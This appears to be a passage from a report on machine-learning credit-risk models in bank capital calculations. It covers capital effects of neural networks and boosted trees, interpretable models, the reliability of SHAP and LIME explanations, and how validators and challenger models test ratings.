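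Fraisse and Laporte measured risk-weighted assets as a percentage of lending and reported the change in percentage points. A fall of 10 points therefore means €10 less in risk-weighted assets and €0.80 less capital per €100 lent, rather than a 10% fall in capital. A chart note in a later summary, *AI and banks' own funds* (Laporte, Fraisse and Buisson, 2022), gives the unit as basis points, which would make the effect a hundred times smaller, but the original table uses percentage points.

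Fraisse and Laporte emphasised that neural networks could reduce risk-weighted assets by 2 to 27 points. That range uses the result from the most favourable of three networks for each bank. On average across the banks, none of the three changed risk-weighted assets by more than two points.

At one bank, all three networks had an AUC of 83 on the 2015 borrowers. Compared with the reference regression, the first left risk-weighted assets unchanged, the second lowered them by 3 points and the third by 27. The bank would have needed €2.16 less capital per €100 lent with the third network than with the first, although the third ranked borrowers no better. The study's largest reduction, 46 points, came from a random forest in its training years. That forest had an AUC of 99 on the companies it was trained on and 85 on those of 2015. Much of its apparent saving probably came from overfitting, since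 its PDs were based on the same training years, which it had fitted almost perfectly.

The researchers concluded that random forests would fail the supervisory tests. Under the ECB's inspection guide of the time, a drop in AUC of more than five points was a warning sign, and the forests' AUC dropped by ten. Random forests were therefore among the techniques least likely to win approval, even though they had the highest AUC on new borrowers. Boosted trees would have been unattractive because they required more capital than the standardised approach.

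Fraisse and Laporte also noticed that the criticisms in the validation reports were mostly about the models' accuracy and stability, and less often about the statistical method or the economic meaning of the inputs, so they did not expect a lack of explainability to hold up approval. But those reports were about regressions, whose workings were already clear without further explanation. By 2022, Laporte and colleagues listed explainability among the regulatory obstacles.

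### Boosted trees at a Spanish bank

Alonso and Carbó (2021), in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, used nearly 75,000 loans from one large Spanish bank. They trained their models on about 60,000 loans and predicted defaults among the rest. For the capital calculation, they compared XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, with Lasso, a penalised regression.

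They sorted the 15,000 test loans by PD into 50 groups of about 300, then merged groups until each grade contained borrowers of similar risk and differed clearly from the next. XGBoost had eight grades and Lasso had six. Required capital was 12.4% to 17% lower with XGBoost than with Lasso, depending on the type of loan. These are percentages of the requirement itself, unlike the French figures.

Both the number of grades and the spread of loans across them contributed to the saving. Lasso gave a large share of the safer loans nearly the same PD, around 1.5%. XGBoost could divide these loans further, which lowered the capital requirement because the capital formula is concave in PD. There is also some evidence that XGBoost measured risk better, because its PDs followed the observed default rates more closely than Lasso's did. However, the deep neural networks did not necessarily predict better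 than simpler machine learning models.

Boosted trees lowered capital in Spain but raised it in France. The studies used different loans, reference models and procedures for forming grades, so neither result can serve as a general estimate. Fraisse and Hurlin concluded that better accuracy need not lower capital, since nothing suggests that the older models were overestimating defaults. They also concluded that any savings come more from distinguishing better between safe and risky borrowers than from estimating each PD more precisely.

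Their note builds on *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2023), a survey of accuracy, capital, interpretability, competition between banks, and governance. Hurlin and Pérignon later argued in *Intelligence artificielle et marché du crédit* (2025) that AI remained rare in capital models partly because it saved banks little capital. The Spanish result suggests a larger saving, but a bank would be unwise to plan on 17% based on one dataset.

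### Pre-trained models and the newer comparisons

For years the main competing methods were regression and ensembles, which combine many models, usually decision trees. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods in 2015 and found that ensembles consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points. But Fraisse and Laporte, who seem to be citing the same benchmark, called its conclusions mixed.

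*A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports that random forests and two versions of boosted trees consistently outperformed logistic regression and single decision trees.

In 2026 a different kind of model, the tabular foundation model, outperformed boosted trees. It is a neural network that its developers train in advance on vast numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The bank gives the network a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, together with the new borrowers, and the network returns PDs for the new ones. Its parameters stay fixed, so the bank doesn't train it on its own loans in the usual way.

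Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 probability of default (PD) datasets and 27 methods on seven loss given default (LGD) datasets. Two pre-trained networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, even though nobody adjusted their settings to the task. Boosted trees had often been the strongest method in earlier comparisons. The networks' advantage was largest in small samples and where defaults were rare.

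This matters for the argument that banks have too little data on large companies for machine learning, because a network that has already learned general patterns from other tables needs fewer of the bank's own defaults. But it cannot learn from artificial tables how a particular group of companies will fare in the next recession. The researchers also used cross-validation, which draws training and test borrowers from the same dataset, so their results are weaker evidence about later years than the French test on 2015.

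Baesens and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks could make supervision easier, because banks could use one method for PD, LGD and perhaps exposure at default, and supervisors would have fewer methods to review. That uniformity would revive Allen's worry that banks with a common supplier will all underestimate the same risks. A bank using a pre-trained network would also find it harder to justify the model's complexity, as supervisors demand, because it has no weights or trees of its own to show an inspector. To meet the ECB's expectations on documentation and outsourcing, it would probably need details of the pre-training from the supplier.

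### Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off is often illusory

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions often accept complex models for no good reason. She thinks a model that people can read directly will usually do about as well when each input means something on its own, as income, debts and late payments do, unlike the pixels of a photograph. She argues this partly because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes a readable one, so it makes sense to look for one.

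Unlike plain logistic regression, the inherently interpretable models Rudin recommends can fit curved relationships and, in some cases, interactions between inputs.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the explainable boosting machine works. The computer fits a very small decision tree to a single input, such as the debt ratio, updates the remaining errors, and moves on to the next input. It cycles through all the inputs up to ten thousand times. Because each tree uses only one input, all the trees for the debt ratio add up to one curve, and the model's score is the sum of the curves for all the inputs.

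A validator could print the curve for the debt ratio and might see that risk is flat up to a ratio of 0.4 and then climbs. If the curve fell again at 0.9, the validator would ask why. The developer can also add terms for pairs of inputs, so that a late payment counts for more at an indebted company. An ordinary boosted-tree model can't be read this way, because each of its trees may mix several inputs.

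Other designs start from regression. In 2022, Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed penalised logistic tree regression, which adds yes-or-no rules from small decision trees to a logistic regression as inputs, each with its own weight. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) uses borrowers' histories as inputs. The regression gives each history a curve of weights over time, so an analyst can see how much recent behaviour counts compared with older behaviour.

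### The evidence for and against Rudin's claim in credit data

Several results support Rudin. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost. The regression on borrowers' histories clearly beat a standard logistic regression and matched XGBoost, including on data from a later period. Fraisse and Hurlin concluded from several studies that interpretable machine learning models can estimate risk as accurately as black-box models. They added that the gains from machine learning tend to level off as models become more complex.

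Much of this evidence comes from researchers with a model to promote. The regression on borrowers' histories was tested by its own developers, and Hurlin helped to develop penalised logistic tree regression, one of the two examples that Fraisse and Hurlin cite. Such researchers may be right, but they choose the data and how much effort to spend tuning the rival model. Independent benchmarks on many datasets would be more convincing.

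The studies in which ensembles beat regression are weaker evidence against Rudin's claim than they seem, because most of them use a plain logistic regression or a single decision tree as the simple model. They show that credit data contain curved relationships and interactions that a straight-line model misses. An explainable boosting machine can capture most of the curved relationships and some of the interactions, so a fair test has to include one or a similar model.

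Pre-trained networks are a more serious challenge to readable models. Most of the results that favour readable models show that they can match XGBoost, but in tests by Baesens and colleagues the best pre-trained networks had the strongest average results of any method. A readable model that matches XGBoost may therefore still perform worse than these networks, especially in small portfolios.

An interpretable model becomes harder to understand as it grows. A person can study 15 curves, but most board members could not follow a model with 200 curves and 500 pairs of inputs, even though each part is simple. A bank that wants the benefit of an interpretable model therefore has to keep it small, which may make it less accurate.

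On present evidence, Rudin is probably right that readable models can be as accurate as boosted trees in many ordinary loan portfolios with plenty of data. It is still unclear whether they can match pre-trained networks.

### What gain would justify the complexity

The ECB and the EBA set no threshold for the gain, but the experiments suggest how a bank could measure it meaningfully.

A bank should compare its machine learning model with the best readable model it can build from the same data. In the French study, the random forest's advantage was four points over the reference regression but only two over the penalised regression. If a bank uses a neglected regression from 2008 as the benchmark, part of the measured gain will come from the old model being out of date.

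The test borrowers should come from more than one later year, and the bank should not have used them to train the model, adjust its settings or form its grades.

The gain also has to be larger than chance would produce. A bank with 20,000 borrowers and a default rate of 1% has 200 defaults a year. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 83 based on 200 defaults has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. With 2,000 defaults, the margin is about 1.1 points. Testing both models on the same borrowers gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, since both tend to be wrong about the same ones, but a one-point gain in a single year at this bank could still easily be luck. The bank should also train the complex model several times with different random seeds, and the gain should exceed the differences between those runs.

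No supervisor has adopted a rule of thumb for this trade-off, but a sensible one would treat a gain of about one AUC point over the best readable model as too little to justify a model that nobody can read. A gain of three points or more, repeated over several later years that include a bad one, would be hard to dismiss if the PDs also matched the default rates in each grade. For gains between one and three points, the decision should depend on the portfolio. Two points may be worth having on millions of credit card accounts, because the bank can confirm the gain quickly and staff rarely override a rating. The same gain is worth less on a portfolio of 300 large companies, where the bank can't confirm it and analysts need to understand each rating.

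The bank should leave the capital saving out of this comparison, because the three French networks with the same AUC produced very different capital requirements. It could also include its best readable model in the application, so that the supervisor can test both models on the same borrowers.

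## Whether explanations of a complex model can be relied on

A bank that thinks a complex model's extra accuracy is worth the complexity still has to explain the model, which nobody can read directly. It usually relies on separate tools that estimate how much each input contributes to the finished model's results. Supervisors accept such tools, but in experiments on credit models, some of the tools identified the reasons for a rating no better than picking inputs at random would.

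### What the law requires and what the ECB adds

The CRR requires estimates such as PD and LGD to be "plausible and intuitive" and based on the material drivers of risk. Other articles require the model's inputs to form a reasonable basis for its predictions. Outsiders must be able to understand how the bank graded a borrower, repeat the grading, and judge whether it was appropriate. The bank must also document the circumstances in which the model works poorly.

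A regression's list of weights explains much of how the model produces its estimates. Where a machine learning model has no such list, the ECB expects the bank to use a set of explanation tools to support the plausibility of its estimates. These tools should show how much each driver contributes across all predictions, how the model's output varies with each driver, and how much the key drivers contributed to each individual prediction.

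The ECB says explanations should be at least "robust, accurate and actionable". It defines only "actionable", which means that the recipient can act on the explanation, for example by overriding a rating. It gives no measure of accuracy. The depth of an explanation should depend on how the recipient uses the model, and every recipient should know how complex the model is.

The bank also has to control the tools it uses to explain the model. It should keep up with the state of the art and document each tool's weaknesses, particularly if the tool is itself a model. Validators should examine at least once a year whether the tools are suitable. They need the tools for their own work, for instance to find out why a model's performance has fallen, so a bad tool can also weaken their checks on the model.

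The EBA recommends studying each driver's effect while holding the other inputs constant, then asking whether that effect makes economic sense. If a non-financial variable predicts default, the bank should find out what it reflects in financial terms. For example, if customers who apply for loans at night default more often, the bank should ask whether this stands in for something like irregular income, and whether income data would predict default just as well.

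### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

SHAP, the tool that Intesa Sanpaolo used on its approved model, is based on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. In a credit model, the inputs are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between a borrower's PD and a reference PD.

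The division is difficult because an input's effect depends on the other inputs. In an invented example, a model uses three inputs. A reference company with moderate debt, no late payments and plenty of cash has a PD of 2%. The company that the analyst wants to explain has high debt, a late payment and little cash, and its PD is 8%. The analyst starts with the reference company and switches its inputs to the other company's values, in every combination:

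| Inputs switched | PD from the model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| High debt | 3.5% |
| Late payment | 3.0% |
| Little cash | 2.5% |
| High debt and late payment | 6.5% |
| High debt and little cash | 5.0% |
| Late payment and little cash | 3.5% |
| All three | 8.0% |

The late payment adds 3 percentage points if the analyst has already switched the debt, and 1 point otherwise. The three inputs can be switched in six orders, and the debt comes before the late payment in three of them. The late payment's average effect across the six orders, which is its Shapley value, is therefore 2 points. The same calculation gives 3 points for the debt and 1 point for the lack of cash. The three values add up to 6 points, the difference between the two companies.

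The general formula for the Shapley value of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every combination S that leaves out input i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the PD after the analyst has switched those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the late payment, the formula gives:

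1/3 × (3.0 − 2.0) + 1/6 × (6.5 − 3.5) + 1/6 × (3.5 − 2.5) + 1/3 × (8.0 − 5.0) = 2.0

Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies a short list of conditions. For example, the values must add up to the total, and an input that never changes the result must get zero.

Even an exact Shapley value is easy to misread. The table shows that the company's PD would be 5% without the late payment, not the 6% a reader would get by subtracting the payment's Shapley value of 2 points. The difference arises because the late payment is much more harmful in combination with high debt. The Shapley method splits this extra risk equally between the two inputs, so the three final numbers don't show that it came from the combination. An analyst who discovers that the late payment was a clerical error should rerun the model without it, not subtract its Shapley value.

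### Why practical versions are approximations

Three inputs produce eight combinations and 20 produce more than a million. With several hundred inputs, no computer could try them all. General-purpose tools therefore try a random sample of combinations, so two runs can give different values for the same borrower. Models made of decision trees have faster, exact methods, but the results still depend on the choice of reference.

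Most tools use a background sample of real borrowers instead of a single reference company, and average over that sample. A builder may look risky because of its industry when compared with all companies, but because of its debt when compared with other builders.

Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. Suppose a model uses a company's debt ratio but ignores its interest costs, which nearly always rise and fall with debt. One version of the method changes each input independently of the others. It correctly gives interest costs a value of zero, because the model ignores them. But it also runs the model on companies with heavy debts and almost no interest costs. Such companies are very rare, so if the model did use both inputs, the explanation would rest partly on predictions about cases the model had never learned from.

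Another version fills in the missing inputs with values typical of companies that resemble the borrower on the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it also uses interest costs to infer the level of debt, so interest costs can receive up to half the credit for a prediction even if the model never used them. That result would mislead a supervisor who wants to know what the model calculates, although it may be useful to someone who wants to know what information the rating reflects. The bank should therefore document which version it used.

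### Simpler tools, and what respondents told the EBA

In a sensitivity analysis, the bank changes one input, reruns the model and records how the PD changes. A partial dependence plot extends this to a whole portfolio. The bank might set every borrower's debt ratio to 0.1 and average the resulting PDs, repeat this at 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and plot the averages as a curve. The average can hide opposite effects. If fast growth raises the risk of young companies and lowers that of old ones, the curve for growth may be flat. Plotting a separate line for each borrower would show the difference.

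Another common tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for cases similar to one borrower's. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the result. In its 2021 discussion paper, the EBA cautioned that each technique gives only a partial understanding of a model and that choosing among them can be difficult.

In 2023 the EBA published figures on how respondents to its consultation made their models explainable. Shapley values accounted for 40%, better reporting and documentation for 28%, graphical tools for 20% and sensitivity analysis for 8%. The EBA presents these as percentages of its 14 respondents, but 40% of 14 is not a whole number. All four figures fit a total of 25 answers, so they are probably shares of answers rather than of respondents. They indicate which tools were popular among these respondents, but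 not how many European banks used each one.

### A test on American credit card applicants

The most detailed public test of these tools comes from consumer lending in the United States, where lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Blattner and Spiess conducted the test with FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and reported it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase. Using credit bureau data on more than 600,000 people who had applied for a card, they mainly compared a logistic regression with 44 inputs to two complex models, a boosted-tree model and a neural network, with 652 inputs each.

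Five technology companies and the research team then applied nine versions of the tools to 3,000 applicants whose PD was above 10%, the cut-off for rejection. Each tool had to name four inputs as the reasons for each rejection. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests:

- They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four inputs. If the tool had found the real reasons, the model should usually reject that person too.
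- They changed the four inputs, where possible in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the PD fell.

As a benchmark, they repeated both tests with four random inputs. The SHAP column below covers the four tools that identified the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values, which are those that raised the PD most.

| Average result | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Random inputs |
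|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: similar applicants accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: change in PD | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: change in PD | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools clearly beat random choice, while LIME did little better than chance in the first test and no better in the second. On the regression, however, LIME produced the larger fall in PD. A bank that had tried LIME only on its old regression would therefore have been misled about how well LIME performs on a neural network.

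Two other tools also calculated Shapley values but ranked them by size, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the probability of default. Such a tool can list a long, spotless credit history as a reason for rejection because the history had a large effect. The complex models accepted 24% of the similar applicants with the worse of the two tools. The underlying calculation was the same, so a validator needs to check both how the bank computes the values and how it turns them into reasons.

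Even the best tool only partly explained the complex models. Changing the four inputs it named brought just 15% of the rejected applicants below the cut-off. In a model with 652 inputs, each has a small effect, and several may describe the same thing, such as late mortgage payments over 30, 60 and 90 days. Blattner and Spiess concluded that users should interpret the named inputs together with the inputs correlated with them.

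The tools also gave different reasons from one another. For the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, compared with 2.4 for the regression. Two LIME tools shared only 0.3. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, agreement between the better SHAP tools rose to about 2.3. Blattner and Spiess regard much of the disagreement as a matter of detail. That is partly convincing, but broad categories also make chance agreement more likely. With just four categories, based on type of loan product, all the tools, good and bad, shared an average of 3.5 reasons out of four.

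Their further tests are more relevant to capital because they examined a model's behaviour as a whole. Some tools identified inputs that accounted for much of this behaviour, and for much of the change in the model's predictions and performance on data from a different period. Others did no better than choosing inputs at random. The successful tools partly answer Allen's objection that explanations only help to reconstruct past decisions. But they don't show that a bank could foresee how its model would behave in the next recession, because they explained changes already in the data.

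### Artificial data with known drivers

Real loan data has no known right answer against which to check an explanation, so researchers can test explanation tools on artificial data instead. *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a 2022 Banco de España working paper by Alonso and Carbó, took this approach. They generated loan data in which they had set how much each input affected default, trained complex models on it, and checked whether the tools identified the inputs that mattered. SHAP did this better than permutation importance, which scrambles one input at a time and measures how much accuracy the model loses. But the results varied considerably with the data and the type of model.

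The weakness of this method is that the researchers know what drives default in the data, but not what the model has learned. If the model wrongly relies on an irrelevant input, a tool that correctly shows this will score badly. To distinguish the model's errors from the tool's, a bank could also test its tools on a model whose workings it knows, such as a regression with a few added combinations of inputs.

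### Different reasons for the same borrower

Newer studies have tested whether explanations stay the same when nothing important has changed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined a neural network that confidently rejected a loan applicant from a widely used German dataset. The main reasons SHAP gave for the rejection varied substantially when the researchers repeated the procedure. Some of the variation came from SHAP's random sampling, and some from retraining the network, which can produce an equally accurate model that works differently inside. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, while SHAP's sampling caused more on large ones.

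The same study found that the choice of measure can hide instability in a model's explanations. Two explanations may assign similar amounts to most inputs, and so appear stable, but rank different inputs highest. Analysts usually read only the top of the list, so a bank that reports the average difference between Shapley values may overstate how stable its explanations are for the people who use them.

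Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, studied the overall ranking of inputs rather than single predictions. They trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 77.4 and 78.1, but how consistently SHAP ranked an input across them depended on the input's importance. Calling an input "the eighth most important driver" may therefore describe one training run rather than a lasting feature of the borrowers.

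Different tools can also rank the inputs of one model differently. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the input ranked first by LIME, whether the applicant owned a home, was eleventh under SHAP. The two rankings of the eight shared inputs agreed too weakly to rule out chance. Two random lists of ten from the 17 inputs the study analysed with SHAP would share about six, so an overlap of eight shows only limited agreement. Eight of the 17 inputs were needed to account for 80% of the total SHAP contributions, so a summary that names three or four drivers would leave out a substantial part of the total.

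These results affect how a supervisor should read the ECB's demand for robust explanations. If a bank stores its random seeds, an inspector can reproduce an explanation, but that only shows that the calculation is repeatable. To show that the explanation is robust, the bank has to change the seed and get nearly the same reasons.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

The main objection to explanation tools is that they can satisfy a reviewer and still misdescribe the model. Suppose a tool listed debt, late payments and a lack of cash as the inputs behind every company's risk rating. Almost anyone would find that plausible, so a reviewer who judged the explanation by whether it made sense would approve the model, even if it relied heavily on an input that should be irrelevant, such as which branch had typed in the data. Explanations can also be manipulated, so a supervisor cannot treat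 one supplied by the bank as independent evidence.

Inherently interpretable models largely avoid this problem, because the curves or weights that people read are the model itself.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) takes the view that a tool only has to be good enough for a stated task, even if it doesn't describe the whole model. It found no tool that was best for every regulatory purpose and advised lenders to choose one for the particular model and task. For a modest task, such as checking whether more debt ever lowers a company's PD, a validator can vary the debt and rerun the model. The answer comes straight from the model, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong, though the validator still has to choose realistic cases.

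This reply is convincing for narrow tasks that the bank defines in advance. It is weaker when a supervisor wants assurance that the model has no serious hidden fault, because nobody knows beforehand which inputs or borrowers to check. Blattner and Spiess warned, with medium confidence, that reducing a model to a few key drivers may lose information about how it behaves in unusual situations, which are the situations banks hold capital for. On present evidence, a bank can reasonably use a well-tested SHAP tool to help an analyst understand a rating, but a list of sensible drivers should count for little as proof that the model is sound.

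Whether a tool is good enough depends on the job, and so does the test:

| Purpose of the explanation | Test | Result that should rule the tool out |
|---|---|---|
| To give an analyst the reasons for one rating | Change the named inputs, then random and correlated ones | The other inputs move the PD just as much |
| To show what drives the model overall | Apply the tool to a model with known workings and correlated inputs | It credits inputs that the model ignores |
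| To give reasons that last | Repeat with new seeds, new background samples and a retrained model | The main reasons often change for the same borrower |
| To help validators find faults | Plant faults in copies of the model | Validators find no more of them with the tool than without it |

A bank should run the first three on its own portfolio and report the results separately for groups such as small companies or borrowers with short histories, because the tool can fail for one group even when its average result is good.

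The test with planted faults would do most to settle the dispute, because it measures whether people reach better conclusions, whereas the experiments described above mostly scored the tools' output. A supervisor could prepare 20 copies of a credit model and damage ten of them, for example by making late payments lower the PD of small exporters. Two groups of validators would examine all 20, one with the explanation tool and one with only ordinary performance tests. The ten undamaged copies are essential, because a tool that made validators suspicious of every model would also lead them to flag all ten damaged ones.

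## Whether validators and challenger models can find a bad model

A bank's validators have to test a model's predictions as well as check its explanations. The EBA published a handbook in August 2023 on how validators should work (EBA, 2023). According to a consultancy's summary, Iason's *EBA Supervisory Handbook on the Validation of Rating Systems* (2023), they should list every deficiency, judge how severe it is and how it affects the model's performance, and state how confident they are in their results.

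### How far validators stand apart from developers

The ECB expects large and complex banks to put model development and validation in separate units under different senior managers. It also accepts separate units under the same senior manager, and it allows small banks to use a shared unit. A bank that uses machine learning extensively may need a stricter arrangement than it otherwise would.

Independence also depends on how validators work. The ECB wants them to have their own access to the bank's databases so they don't have to rely on figures the developers prepared. It also warns that commenting on each stage of development may not be an effective challenge, and asks validators for an overall conclusion on the model. A validator who has already agreed to many small choices may find it hard to reject the finished model.

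ESBG, the savings banks' association, argued in its *Response to consultation on supervisory handbook on the validation of rating systems* that supervisors should look at whether validators decide objectively, not at formal structures. That is the right aim, but an inspector can check an organisation chart much more easily than a validator's objectivity.

### The checks on a new model

Suppose a bank wants to calculate regulatory capital using a boosted-tree model it has built to rank companies. The validators first check why the developers left some companies out of the data, whether the database contains every default, and whether the IT system calculates exactly what the documentation describes.

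Validators then question the design, including the hyperparameters the developers chose, such as the number of trees and the number of questions allowed in each tree. The EBA noted that these choices often rest on human judgement and recommended that validators check the reasoning. If the developers allowed ten questions per tree, the validators could rebuild the model with three. If the results barely change, the extra questions add complexity with little benefit.

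Next, the validators test the model on companies that the developers did not use to train it or to choose its settings. Developers can easily break the second condition by accident. If they try 200 combinations of settings and keep the one that does best on the test companies, its result will be partly due to luck, and the test will overstate how well the model works.

An out-of-time test, which uses companies from a later period, is harder to pass because the economy may have changed. The EBA warned that machine learning ratings may follow current conditions more closely than traditional ratings, which could make capital requirements jump. Validators therefore check both the ranking and how many companies change grade from year to year.

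Validators retrain the model with different random seeds, because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual ratings change. If the AUC stays at 83 but 15% of companies land in a different grade each time, a company's grade depends partly on chance.

Finally, the validators back-test the model by comparing the predicted defaults in each grade with those that occurred. The ECB expects banks to set thresholds for back-testing, ranking power, stability and overrides. If a result breaches its threshold, the bank has to investigate and, if necessary, act.

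Validators first check a model before the bank applies for approval. Afterwards, they repeat the main tests every year and carry out a full validation of important models at least every three years. The ECB says more frequent checks may be appropriate for machine learning models. Validators also check whether the bank has fixed problems raised earlier.

### Why using the same data twice distorts PDs

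When a bank trains a ranking model and sets its PDs on the same borrowers, overfitting can bias the PDs, as the ECB warns.

In an invented example, a bank trains a model on 2,000 companies, 30 of which defaulted, and divides them into two grades. It then applies the model to 2,000 new companies:

| | Grade A (safer) | Grade B (riskier) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training companies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
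| Defaults among them | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| PD the bank assigns | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% on average |
| New companies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defaults among them | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Actual default rate | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |

The model had put some of the defaulted companies in the training data into the bad grade, B, because of accidental features, such as an unusual combination of founding year and region. New companies with those features are no riskier than others. The estimated probability of default is therefore too low for the good grade and too high for the bad one.

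The total number of defaults doesn't reveal the error, because the bank predicted 30 and 30 occurred. But the error still lowers capital. If each company has a €1 million loan with the LGD and maturity used in the earlier examples, the bank holds €153.4 million against the new loans. With the correct PDs it would hold €165.7 million, so it is about 7% short.

A back-test by grade might reveal the problem. If grade A's PD really were 0.5%, the chance of ten or more defaults among 1,000 companies would be about 3%, assuming companies default independently. A bank that investigates any result with a probability below 5% would investigate ten defaults, but one with a 1% threshold would not.

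It is better to avoid the error by measuring default rates on companies left out of training. If the bank has too little data to set many companies aside, it can use cross-validation, so that every company gets a grade from a model trained without it. But none of these models is exactly the one the bank will use. The ECB leaves the method to the bank and asks only that it assess the bias and deal with the consequences.

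### A complex challenger for a simple model

Even a back-test by grade can miss a fault if two errors within the grade cancel out. A challenger model can help find such a fault.

Suppose a bank's approved model is a regression, and one of its grades contains 3,000 companies with a PD of 1%. The validators train a boosted-tree challenger on the same data and look for companies where the two models disagree. They find 600 fast-growing companies with little cash. In the regression, growth lowers the PD of every company, while in the challenger it raises the PD when cash is short.

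The validators write down the definition of this group before looking at what happened to it in a later year. This matters because someone who searches through enough groups after the event will always find one in which the regression did badly by chance. The later year gives these results:

| Companies in the grade | Number | Defaults predicted by the regression | Defaults predicted by the challenger | Actual defaults |
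|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing, little cash | 600 | 6 | 18 | 17 |
| All others | 2,400 | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| Whole grade | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The ordinary back-test compares 30 predicted defaults with 30 actual defaults, so the regression passes. But if the 600 companies really had a PD of 1%, the chance of 17 or more defaulting would be below one in a thousand. If only seven had defaulted, the evidence would have favoured the regression, and the validators would have recorded that the challenger was probably overfitting.

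Before concluding from the challenger's good result that the regression is at fault, the validators check whether the challenger used information that the bank would not have had at the time, such as a note entered after a company missed a payment. They retrain the challenger with other random seeds to see whether it still picks out the same companies. They also ask lending staff whether the pattern makes sense. In this case it does, because a fast-growing company can run out of cash before its customers pay.

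The validators then report the fault to the developers and senior management. The developers could fix it by adding one term to the regression for companies that combine fast growth with little cash. This would keep the model readable, so the validators don't need to recommend replacing it with the challenger. Until the bank fixes the model, it can add a margin to its PD estimates.

Repairing the model may even lower the bank's capital requirement. If the bank splits the grade into 600 fast-growing companies with a PD of 3% and 2,400 others with a PD of 0.5%, the capital required for lending €1 million to each falls from about €222 million to €195 million in total. If the bank leaves the fault alone, the regression will keep making fast-growing companies look safer than they are, which encourages the bank to lend to more of them. If their number doubled and nothing else changed, the grade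 would have about 48 defaults a year while the bank predicted 36.

### A simple challenger for a complex model

The comparison also works in the other direction, with a regression or another readable model as the challenger to an approved boosted-tree model.

The most useful evidence comes from the borrowers whom the simple and complex models grade differently. If both models put 18,500 of 20,000 borrowers in the same grade, any advantage the complex model has in grading must come from the other 1,500. Validators can check which of those borrowers default in a later year. If the simple model's grades predict the defaults just as well, the bank has little reason to keep the complex model. If the complex model does better, validators know where the gain comes from and can ask whether it makes economic sense.

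### How banks use challengers

Machine learning is easier to use in a challenger than in an approved model. The EBA confirmed in 2023 that a challenger may retrain itself whenever new data arrive, without triggering the rules on model changes, as long as the bank does not change the approved model. This is sensible because the bank does not use the challenger to calculate capital. But if the challenger keeps changing, a new disagreement between the two models may reflect a change in the challenger rather than in the borrowers, so validators should also keep a fixed copy of the challenger for comparison.

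Some respondents told the EBA that they used or planned to use machine learning challengers to test a model's robustness and its choice of variables. AFME said one member had used a neural network to challenge a newly developed PD model for unsecured consumer loans. It also mentioned using machine learning to search a finished model's errors for patterns. A pattern means the model has missed information the bank could have used.

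None of these respondents reported how often a challenger had uncovered a serious fault. AFME said that a challenger that clearly outperforms the approved model should ideally replace it, but complained that existing rules make this difficult. A bank may therefore keep calculating capital with a model it knows is worse than the challenger.

### Too few defaults

Validators can do much less when few borrowers default. Suppose a bank assigns a PD of 0.1% to a grade of 200 large companies whose true PD is 0.5%. The bank expects one default every five years but will see about one a year. A test that flags the model at two defaults in a year has only a 26% chance of detecting the error each year. If the validators pool five years of data and set the threshold at four defaults, the chance rises to about 74%, but by then the bank may have held too little capital for five years.

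Setting data aside for testing makes the shortage of defaults worse. A bank with 60 defaults that reserves a fifth of them has 48 for training and only 12 for testing. The EBA raised this problem with the industry in its draft handbook. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2022) saw that as a sign that the EBA was leaving room for judgement.

The ECB asks banks to compare their estimates with outside data, especially for portfolios with few defaults, or to show that no usable data exist. Defaults at other banks can make up for a lack of the bank's own if the borrowers are similar. The EBA's draft *Supervisory handbook on the validation of rating systems* (2022) has separate sections on external data and data scarcity.

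### Challengers with the same blind spot

A challenger model trained on the bank's own database inherits the errors in that database. Suppose the bank sells many of the bad loans it made to property developers, and its system fails to record them as defaults. The approved model and the challenger will both rate property developers as safe, so their agreement doesn't make the rating more reliable. A back-test will also support that rating, because it uses the same incomplete record.

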